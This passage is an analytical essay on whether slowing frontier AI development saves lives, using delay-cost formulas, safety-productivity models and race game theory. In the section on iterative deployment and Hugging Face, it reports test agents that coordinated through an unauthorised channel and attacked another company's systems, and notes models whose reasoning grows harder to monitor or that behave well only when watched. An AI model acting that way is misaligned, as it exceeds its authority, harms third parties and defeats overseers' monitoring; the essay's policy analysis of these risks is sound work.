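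Amodei's forecast makes it possible to estimate what a slower frontier would cost. Suppose that a better model would make medical research s times as fast, and that it arrives one year late. During that year, researchers do work that the better model would have done in 1/s years. Later treatments therefore arrive late by

1 − 1/s years.

If s is 1.5, the delay is four months. At Amodei's tenfold acceleration, it is almost eleven months, and for a treatment that nobody could find without the new model, it is the whole year. If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a four-month delay would mean about 2 million more deaths, and a delay of almost eleven months would mean about 5.6 million more.

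Long trials would absorb this delay only if hospitals had no room for new trials, because an earlier candidate would then have had to wait anyway. Drugs already in trials would be delayed very little. Amodei's tenfold figure is a forecast that already allows for many bottlenecks, so anyone who accepts it should also accept that slowing frontier models would delay medical progress by nearly a year. The evidence from software makes a smaller speedup more plausible for the next few years, though software and medicine have different bottlenecks.

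Governments could also speed up medicine without better models. If they safely removed one year from trials and review, every later drug would arrive a year sooner, and some drugs already in trials would benefit too. Operation Warp Speed showed that this is possible in an emergency, at great expense. If a slowdown covered only general frontier models, developers could still improve specialised tools for biology.

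### Who receives the abundance

Most estimates of AI's benefits add up gains without showing who gets them. Some gains do reach ordinary people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was giving American consumers $172 billion a year in value beyond what they paid, or about $500 per resident. Most of the tools are free or nearly free, and the value to the median user tripled in a year.

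At work, the gains have been less even. *Who is using AI to code?* examined code by 160,000 developers and found that experienced programmers got nearly all of the productivity gain, while those early in their careers saw no significant benefit. Large companies are also ahead in most rich countries. The OECD found that 52% of large firms used AI in 2025, compared with 20% of all firms, and it expects the gap to widen by 2030 unless governments offer more help (Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026)).

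Unequal access to medical treatment leads to deaths. Doctors had effective combinations of HIV drugs by 1996, but a year's treatment cost more than $10,000, and most patients in Africa went without. Access improved in the 2000s, after generic manufacturers cut the price to a few hundred dollars and donors began to pay. Those patients waited far longer after the discovery than the year or two of delay that supporters of pacing request. Amodei recognises the problem in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he is less confident that AI will reduce inequality than that it will invent new treatments.

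Total output alone therefore cannot support the claim that delay causes deaths. If AI doubled a country's output but one family owned all the extra wealth, nobody else would live longer because of it. Any estimate of those deaths has to include only people who would have received the treatment at a price they or their government could pay.

Supporters of speed can answer that a later discovery also delays treatment for poor patients, even when rich patients receive the drug first. This is a good answer if prices fall at a predictable rate after the discovery. It is weaker if poor patients are waiting for a government or donor to pay, because an earlier discovery might then only lengthen their wait. In that case, buying existing medicines for people who lack them would save lives sooner than developing frontier models faster, without adding to the danger from AI.

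## Whether extra time makes AI safer

A delay that postpones cures can still save lives overall if people use the time to make AI safer. Whether it does depends partly on safety productivity, which is how much a year of extra work lowers the probability of catastrophe. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is and how many deaths a delay would cause can still want opposite policies if only one of them expects safety research to succeed quickly.

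### A simple model of the best delay

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that capability stands still during a delay, that the catastrophe probability starts at p, and that research lowers it at a constant rate r. After T years it is p·e^(−rT). Each year of delay also costs d, expressed as the increase in catastrophe probability that would be equally bad. The total loss is

L(T) = p·e^(−rT) + dT.

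Waiting is worthwhile as long as it removes danger faster than it adds costs, which means as long as r·p·e^(−rT) is greater than d. The best delay is therefore

T = ln(pr/d) / r,

or zero if pr is below d. The table uses p = 10% and d = 0.75%, the cost of a year's delay if AI would end all deaths at once.

| r | Danger removed each year | Best delay | Danger left at launch | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
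| 0.05 | 5% | None | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 2.9 years | 7.5% | 9.7% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 4.9 years | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 4.6 years | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 63% | 2.6 years | 0.75% | 2.7% |

At r = 0.05, the first year of waiting isn't worthwhile because it removes about half a percentage point of danger but loses 0.75 points. At r = 0.3, the first year removes about 2.6 points. As in Bostrom's model, the longest delays make sense when research is neither very slow nor very fast, which here means an r of about 0.2.

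Misjudging r in either direction can increase losses, but underestimating it can do more harm. Suppose people wait 4.6 years because they think r is 0.3, and it is really 0.05. They lose 11.4% in total, compared with 10% if they had launched at once. If they launch at once and r is really 0.3, they lose 10% when they could have lost 6%. If these are the only two possible values of r, waiting has the lower expected loss when the chance that r is 0.3 is above about one in four.

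The weakest assumption is that r stays constant. It could rise when researchers get better models to study and fall once they have solved the easy problems. Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little amounts to saying that r was close to zero then and is much higher now. The formula also doesn't apply if companies keep building more capable models during the extra time, because p would then grow while researchers tried to lower it.

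### Waiting to find out whether a technology is harmful

Extra time may also help people learn how dangerous a technology is, even if it doesn't make the technology safer. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this kind of learning in an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector that uses it suffers damage, and some can't switch back.

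Let m be the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and η the chance that a sector is stuck with the new technology afterwards. A sector should switch when

yearly gain from switching > m × λ × η × loss from being stuck.

Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will come, so m falls and more sectors switch to the new technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, m starts at 20%, a disaster, if one is coming, would take 20 years to arrive on average, η is one half, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. By Bayes' rule, m falls to 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

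Surprisingly, faster growth in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. One reason is the assumption that more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth increases the possible damage. The other is that most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them. When the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

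The example also assumes that little is lost by waiting, since the new technology starts out no better than the old one and, at the lower growth rate, is only about 6% better after ten years. If AI were expected to cure major diseases within a decade, its assumed early advantage would be much larger and the best delay shorter. The estimate of 40 to 60 years therefore depends on a modest forecast of AI's benefits and is a poor guide to how long to wait if AI would bring the abundance that Altman or Amodei expects.

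Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports slower adoption in the riskiest sectors, but because it is about diffusion, it doesn't directly show how fast companies should train frontier models. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, and the firms that could do the most harm to others don't always have the most to lose themselves. A uniform tax can't correct the order in which such sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk sectors use the technology freely while banning it in high-risk ones until people are more confident that it is safe.

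### Learning through use

In that model, people learn at the same speed whether everyone uses the new technology or nobody does. Gans (2024) changes this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and often recommends the opposite. In the first of his model's two periods, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so the planner learns nothing without adoption.

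Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that the harm is 3 if it occurs, and that the planner values the second period at 90% of the first. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile only when the probability of harm was below 1/3. If use reveals the harm and the planner can then withdraw AI, adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of

(1 + δ)b / (h + δb) = 1.9 / 3.9 = 49%,

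where b is the benefit, h the harm and δ the weight on the second period. The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own derivation requires a plus. The next table applies his assumptions to four probabilities of harm.

| Probability of harm | Adoption if nobody can learn | If use teaches and AI is reversible | If use teaches and AI is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | Full |
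| 30% | Full | Full | 59% |
| 35% | None | Full | 46% |
| 45% | None | Full | None |

When AI adoption can't be reversed, the chance to learn makes an optimistic planner more careful and a pessimistic one more willing to experiment. At a 30% probability of harm, the planner keeps AI out of part of the economy in case evidence of harm emerges. At 35%, the planner adopts AI in part of the economy to find out whether it is safe enough for the rest.

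Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers discover harms without releasing the technology. He thinks lab tests work well for drugs or building materials but are a poor way to predict how people will respond to a technology. For example, generative AI in schools might demotivate students at first and later give them better ways to learn. A lab test could detect the first effect and miss the second, and regulators might then block something useful.

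This is a good argument for releasing AI tools whose faults people can see and correct, but a poor one for building a system that might take control from humans, because people would discover the harm only when the catastrophe happened. Gans has more familiar dangers in mind, such as automation, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument would apply to loss of control only if smaller failures reliably came first and people responded to them in time.

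### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* models a company that learns both as its technology grows and as time passes. In each period, the company decides how far to scale up the technology, and it cannot scale it back down. Some dangers become visible only after a technology has been in wide use for long enough.

The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares too little about harm to others or captures too much of the gain. The regulator doesn't know exactly how the company learns or how distorted its incentives are. The policy that does best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the technology may grow in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. It sets the cap by working out what it would do if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.

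The company is always free to go more slowly than the cap, but it will do so only if it has learned something discouraging or wants to wait for more information. Because the company is too eager to expand, society would also want it to hold back in those cases, so the regulator doesn't need to tax growth below the cap. If there are finitely many levels of technology, this is also the only such policy that a regulator would always want to keep once the company had made its choices.

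This result supports a cap over a fixed schedule or a one-off decision to allow or forbid a technology, but it doesn't determine how tight the cap should be. A regulator who expects to learn mainly from use would set a looser cap than one who expects to learn mainly by waiting. The regulator also needs a way to measure the technology's level, which is hard for frontier AI because perplexity and other measures miss important abilities.

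### Safety research against a deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) finds that nobody can promise both to keep AI's monthly risk below a ceiling and to let no advance arrive more than a year late without knowing at least a lower limit on safety productivity. Gan considers these as promises a government might make. (Li Gan is not the Joshua Gans of the earlier model.)

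In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−S). The scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgment that, at full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. To estimate how productive safety research is, Gan assumes that a one-year pause at the start would lower that probability to 40%, the AI Futures Project's figure for a regime that limits each company's risk.

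On that assumption, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. In the simple model above, this gives an r of about 1.03 and a best delay of about two and a half years if AI starts with a 10% probability of catastrophe. The 8.3% is a forecaster's judgment converted into a different unit, so it is not evidence that safety research works this well.

In the scenario, the combined hazard from three companies has a ceiling of about 5% a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. If the laboratory used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety productivity is below 17.2/30, or 57%, of the assumed value,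 no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

Gan proposes a policy that can keep both promises at 69% of the assumed value. The laboratory does only safety research for a year, while its computing power quadruples. It can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers receive nothing for 30 months. The policy also relies on the growth of computing power that Davidson considers dangerous if a pause collapses.

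If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can add state risk without providing any protection. In the same scenario, reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if it slowed development by a year. A rule limiting researchers to AI that was 21 months old would raise it by 16.8 points, mainly because it would prolong the last and most dangerous stage.

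### Whether to wait for better models to study

Some people want to develop capable models before pausing because researchers could learn more from them. Gan tests this idea by moving a one-year pause to different points in the 18 months. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results remain useful, pausing immediately is best and reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. It is still best if research becomes three times as productive by the end.

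Waiting for better models before pausing helps if research becomes three times as productive and half of what people learn from early models doesn't apply to later ones. The best pause then begins after about nine months and leaves a 27% probability of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. The reduction is small even under these favourable assumptions because development continues unprotected during the wait.

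These figures assume a scenario that starts with AI that has already automated software engineering, so they can't show whether developers should hurry to reach that point. They do weaken the case for continuing at full speed beyond it in the hope that safety research will become easier.

### More computing power instead of more time

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion paper by the same author, considers how a laboratory could do more safety research without delaying any capability advance, by moving computing power from customers to safety. The laboratory initially uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. If customers give up 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months, and the laboratory does most of the extra safety work early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%.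 If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

If customers give up no more than this, also allowing the laboratory to slow capability research lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than one percentage point. Supporters of speed could reasonably conclude that companies should spend much more on safety before anyone asks them to slow down. But a 51% probability of catastrophe is still extremely high, and customers would have to give up more to lower it further. As that sacrifice grows, slowing capability research eventually adds more safety for the same sacrifice than further safety spending does.

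Extra computing power also speeds up safety learning less than one might expect. Under the model's assumptions, half of ordinary safety learning needs no computing power of its own, for example because employees learn by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that goes to safety. Tripling that share from 5% to 15% speeds up learning by only about 37%. If more chips can't speed up the people, ideas and experiments behind safety research, time matters even more.

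The comparison further assumes that customers can use all the computing power that becomes free when development ends. If they can't, finishing early is worth less to them and slowing capability research sacrifices less. The answer also depends on the share of computing power that capability research uses. If that share is above 64%, slowing the research is the option that sacrifices less. The paper cites one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than paying customers. If most of that was capability research, the accounts support slowing the frontier.

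### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman favour waiting because they assume people learn as time passes, while Gans often favours faster adoption because he assumes they learn only through use. The speed-limit model allows for both kinds of learning, and the regulator adjusts the cap accordingly. Gan's two papers treat safety as something researchers produce, so a delay helps only if they do useful work during it.

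The models also describe different dangers. Someone can consistently follow Gans on chatbots in schools, where people can observe the harm and change the rules, and Gan on systems that might escape human control. Companies could then release modest tools quickly while limiting the growth of frontier capability. People confuse the two dangers when they treat the success of ordinary products as evidence that they can learn safely from any system, however capable.

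### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt, and that rapid feedback is the best way to handle the problems of deployment. Millions of users try things that no test team would think of. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its faults should be small enough to correct.

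This argument is persuasive for faults that users notice and report. But a system that behaves well while people watch it would produce few reports, even if it later behaved badly. People also learn nothing from public use about models that companies keep for themselves, such as the three that speed up Anthropic's research.

Iterative deployment also funds faster development, so a company can learn more about safety every year and still have less time to apply what it learns before the next advance. OpenAI said in the same essay that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift and that it would then change its plans, so its policy doesn't rule out slower frontier development.

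The companies' stronger argument is that capable models can help with safety research. In an August 2026 study, automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. Anthropic's models had earlier made much more progress than two human researchers on an open safety problem. If AI can do this work reliably, r will rise as models improve, and a laboratory could run thousands of such researchers at once. Safety research would not have had this help if a pause had begun before these systems existed.

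Ten successful mitigations don't show how much the probability of catastrophe fell. People can count a failure as mitigated only after recognising it, and the most dangerous failures may be ones nobody has recognised. Automated researchers can also speed up capability research. If companies assign most of them to that work, automation could make safety research more productive but leave less time for it.

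The study still gives good reason to think that extra time would be more useful now than in 2023. It supports a slowdown in which laboratories use their existing models for safety research at least as strongly as it supports racing to build better ones, because developers can benefit from the automated researchers they already have without training a more capable model.

### What happened at Hugging Face

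The most serious sign that AI capabilities may be advancing faster than safety came in July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, some agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to METR's investigation, published in August, the test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 joined the attack.

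METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test would score them. They apparently pursued their assigned goal far beyond the exercise's limits, without planning to harm Hugging Face. Developers had known about milder forms of this misalignment for years but had not eliminated it before the agents became capable of attacking another company.

According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI then moved to contain them. Its monitoring had failed to reveal the cause until a week after the attack ended, which would have been a very long delay if the agents had been trying to cause lasting damage.

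Supporters of iterative development can rightly argue that the industry learned a great deal from the incident at a tolerable level of harm, and that laboratories became more careful afterwards, but Hugging Face had no say in the experiment that affected it.

In the simple model, the incident is better evidence about p than about r. It suggests that current systems are more dangerous than developers thought, which makes the best delay longer if safety research works. It doesn't show how quickly researchers could correct such behaviour with another year.

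OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor bears more directly on r. If models' written reasoning reveals less as they improve, the same amount of safety work achieves less. A moderate fall in r can justify a slightly longer delay. In the earlier table, the best wait rises from 4.6 to 4.9 years as r falls from 0.3 to 0.2. A fall to 0.05 removes the case for waiting, at least at that level of danger.

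The finding is also a reason to do the work before models become even harder to monitor. If researchers can learn more from models while they are still readable, a pause now is more useful than a pause of the same length later. But automated researchers may make later work faster, which would favor a later pause. The available evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

### What would measure safety productivity

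Measuring r directly requires knowing the probability of catastrophe from a given system before and after a year of safety work, and there is no past record of either probability. Gan says nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard. Published values of r are either forecasters' judgments or numbers modellers chose to show what would follow from them.

Researchers could measure something close to it. They could give a safety team six months to make a frontier model safer while keeping its capability fixed. Independent testers who did not know which version they had would then compare how often each version deceived users, evaded monitoring or exceeded its authority. If the rate of serious failures fell from 40 to 20 in 10,000 tasks, r for those failures would be ln 2 divided by half a year, or about 1.4 per year.

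The researchers would also have to test whether the improvement lasts. They could apply the same methods to the next, more capable model without developing them further, and measure its failures. If most of the gain disappeared, early safety research would do little to protect later systems. In Gan's scenario, his policy of learning first fails at the assumed productivity if half of the safety knowledge is lost as capability rises.

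Even a careful experiment would leave it uncertain how test failures relate to the probability of catastrophe. A model might recognise the test and behave better than it would elsewhere. Rare failures are also hard to rule out, because testers need about three million independent tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. Halving the number of small failures might halve the probability of catastrophe, or hardly change it if a catastrophe would have a different cause.

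But a decision about delay doesn't require an exact value of r. If AI has a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe and a year of delay costs 0.75 points, some delay is worthwhile if r exceeds 0.075, meaning research removes more than about 7% of the danger in a year. At a 1% probability of catastrophe, r would have to exceed 0.75, meaning research removes more than half of the danger in a year. An experiment that could reliably show whether r is above or below such thresholds would settle more of the dispute than another estimate of p.

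## Whether one developer can slow down while rivals continue

Careful developers often say they can't slow down because a less careful rival would take the lead. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he rejects a pause that authoritarian states would not join. The argument assumes that the rival would keep going at the same speed and take fewer precautions, and that being first matters a great deal. Economists and game theorists have examined these assumptions with models of races, and their results differ on how much one developer's restraint can achieve.

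### A payoff table for two countries

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two countries for RAND, an American research organisation. Each country either develops AGI cautiously or races by neglecting safety. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of winning, but a cautious country facing a racing one wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both lose c, which represents the danger of catastrophe.

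Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 20% and c is 10. Each cell gives the first country's expected payoff, then the second's.

| | Second country is cautious | Second country races |
|---|---|---|
| First country is cautious | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| First country races | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone wouldn't solve it because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

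If the catastrophe is worse and c is 40, the table changes.

| | Second country is cautious | Second country races |
|---|---|---|
| First country is cautious | 60, 60 | −4, 44 |
| First country races | 44, −4 | 20, 20 |

A country that expects its rival to be cautious now prefers caution, which yields 60, to racing, which yields 44. If it expects its rival to race, it prefers to race, because racing yields 20 and caution yields −4. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, which makes this a coordination game. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 24 in this example.

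Under these payoffs, caution is the better choice when q, the probability that the rival will be cautious, is greater than 24/c. That threshold is 60% when c is 40 and 24% when c is 100. When c is 10, racing is better even if the rival is certain to be cautious. A worse catastrophe therefore reduces the trust that restraint requires, but a country that is certain its rival will race still gains 24 by racing too.

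Governments can change their minds, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one of them reaches AGI. In the first table, a country gains 14 by racing against a cautious rival. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable as long as its ordinary returns per round are at least roughly 0.74 higher than those from racing. If the chance is 50%, they have to be 14 higher. An agreement is therefore much easier to sustain while AGI is some way off.

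### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a race that is already under way. Let π be the probability that an AGI is aligned, V its value, I the cost of deploying it and D the cost of a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe harms the leader and the follower equally, so the harm D cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. The difference between the two is πV − I, however large D is.

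Suppose that π is 80%, V is 100, I is 10 and D is 1,000. The leader expects −130 and the follower −200. Both would be far better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. Tan calls this situation the "suicide region". Here it covers every V between 12.5, where leading becomes better than following, and 262.5, where the leader's expected payoff becomes positive. If D were only 100, the region would end at 37.5, so a worse catastrophe makes the region wider. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

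Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe. Suppose that when one developer holds back, its rival spends longer on safety and raises π from 80% to 85%. Waiting then yields −0.15D and deploying first yields 70 − 0.2D, so waiting is better if D is above 1,400. A large enough catastrophe can therefore deter a developer if holding back gives its rival more time for safety.

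Tan also expects that smaller disasters won't slow the race. That is too strong, since OpenAI temporarily paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Sharing the AGI's value might help more. In the example with D at 100, the suicide region disappears if the loser receives 40% of that value. With D at 1,000, the loser needs about 49%. But a winner powerful enough to dominate everyone could break its promise to share.

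The model can also represent a developer who thinks it is more careful than its rival. If this developer believes its own AGI would be five percentage points more likely to be aligned, and D is 1,000, it gains another 50 by going first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It would then deploy even an AGI with no economic value. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, but at least one is wrong. Even if one is slightly safer, helping it win may achieve little. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably make a race safer when their competitors are nearly as careful.

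### The number of rivals and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model in which several teams decide how much safety to give up for speed. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. A high μ means that capability matters more than taking risks. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

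If there are n teams and none of them knows any team's capability, even its own, the probability of disaster is

1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least en. The table applies this formula and the ones for better-informed teams, with μ set at 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
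| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The danger usually increases with the number of teams, the enmity between them and, more surprisingly, how much they know about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to gamble.

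In the preliminary draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) object that in the older model even the smallest lead guarantees victory. If luck also matters, making capabilities public can reduce the danger, because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less. Disclosure could then reduce competition between two countries with a clear gap between them, but increase the pressure on American companies that are only a few months apart.

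### What one company's restraint achieves

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit companies whether or not they joined the race, so they might as well try to win. But the researchers also found that if one company credibly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too.

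Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models this question quantitatively, using the 18-month scenario from Gan's other papers. Three competing laboratories each start with half of their computing power devoted to capability research. One then cuts that research, and its rivals respond in whatever way is best for them. The last two columns of the table follow from the model's formulas.

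| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' share | Probability of catastrophe | Its chance of winning the prize | Its expected payoff compared with racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 33% | 100% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | about 15% | about 97% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | about 1% | about 78% |

In this model, when one company slows down, the danger falls considerably and its rivals slow a little too. A company that nearly stops gives up almost all chance of winning. A company that cuts research to 5% also falls well behind, but it loses only about 3% of its expected payoff because it is more likely to survive.

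A common rule would achieve much more. If all three laboratories cut research to 5%, the probability of catastrophe would be 40%, and at 0.06% it would be about 6%. But no company would voluntarily stay at the lower level, because each could gain by speeding up again.

If one company slows down slightly, its rivals may slow down or speed up. The model implies that they slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each company would keep without winning, where N is the number of companies. With two companies, this is always true. With five, the prize has to be worth more than 15 times as much, or the rivals speed up. The model also assumes that all companies are equally dangerous at the same speed, so it doesn't test the claim that the cautious company's rivals are less careful. If they are, its restraint removes less of the danger.

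Some company heads have said they would slow down if everyone else did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Hassabis and Amodei at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined, Hassabis replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Amodei has since argued against a pause. If their January answers were sincere, these two companies were in a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

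### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. Supporters of racing usually assume that AGI will let whoever controls it dominate everyone else. The paper replies that a country which expects to be dominated has a reason to attack before its rival finishes. The winner could also lose control of its AGI, or a small group inside the country could seize it.

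They also doubt that winning would bring such complete power. If the losing country could catch up or use the technology soon afterwards, it would have less to fear. In the first payoff table, raising B from 20 to 60 cuts the gain from racing from 24 to 12. Mutual restraint would then be stable if the loss from catastrophe were above 12.

Their most important objection is that racing makes the rival more likely to race. The payoff table treats the two choices as independent, but governments watch each other and respond. Suppose that in the original prisoner's dilemma, the rival matches a country's choice 90% of the time, whether that choice is caution or racing. Caution then yields 56.6 on average and racing 52.4. If the rival matches it only 70% of the time, caution yields 49.8 and racing 57.2. The case for restraint can therefore depend on how strongly the rival responds, which nobody has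 measured. In *AI as a trojan horse race*, the blogger worldspiritsockpuppet also argues that going fast is not clearly good, even for a selfish country.

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024, in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, that a country only months behind on AGI might be left behind permanently, so any arms control agreement in a tight race would be extremely unstable. This is a serious objection to an agreement made just before superintelligence, but a much weaker objection to one made years earlier, when a short lead matters less and there is time to respond to cheating.

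### The United States and China

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones on average, which gives a rough idea of how much the United States could slow down alone. If American developers went at half speed while Chinese developers kept their pace, China would catch up in 14 months. If American developers slowed by only 10%, it would take 70 months. Three 90-day waits would also use up the lead if each delayed progress by the full 90 days. Fear of China is therefore a poor reason to reject every modest slowdown, though it is a good reason not to stop alone for years.

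These calculations assume that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese developers partly copy American models, slower American progress would slow them too. But the estimate averages over many models, and one Chinese laboratory might be closer than the average. Theft of an American model could also remove the lead at once.

Chip export controls can lengthen the American lead. Successive American administrations have used them to keep advanced technology from strategic competitors. Suppose the controls gave the United States an 80% chance of winning if both countries raced, and 70% if only China did. With the same prizes as before, the United States would then gain 8 instead of 24 by racing when China also races, so it would give up less by being cautious. The United States could use that advantage to develop more carefully. If it used the controls only to stay further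 ahead, China might conclude that it had to race harder, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn.

Neither government has shown much interest in slowing down. Trump opposes it, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. The Free Press Journal reported that Chinese leaders rejected the calls from Anthropic and OpenAI. Such statements matter because they affect whether each side believes the other would ever stop. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, if both sides think it likely enough that the other will never stop, they race until disaster, even if each would have stopped along with the other. Public refusals may partly be bargaining, since neither government wants to appear ready to stop first, but they still reduce trust.

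The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. RAND's model suggests that talking won't change their choices if both believe winning is worth the risk, because they are then in a prisoner's dilemma. If both come to believe that the danger outweighs the prize, restraint becomes possible, but each also has to know that the other believes it. Joint study of incidents such as the Hugging Face attack could help. China may also care less about developing AI first. Abraham and colleagues cite signs that it concentrates on spreading AI through its economy once someone has developed it.

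### Antitrust law

American companies face a legal obstacle to slowing down together, even if their leaders trust each other. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without asking whether they did any good. They judge many other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it. If leading laboratories agreed to delay better models, customers could argue that the agreement denied them better products.

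A safety motive is a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against its members competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Cooperation can also be a cover for self-interest. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American car makers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled.

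Companies have more freedom to do joint research and write technical standards. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act applies the rule of reason to qualifying projects. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* suggests treating standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. This distinction is sensible but hard to maintain, because slower research means fewer new products. The paper also cites a law firm's warning that even the regular meetings on safety standards under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

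Congress could solve the problem by setting the limit itself, since companies would then be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other. It could also pass a narrow exemption for agreements that a public agency approves and supervises. Without either law, companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular agreement, but a favourable answer would not stop customers or state governments from suing.

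### What verification would need

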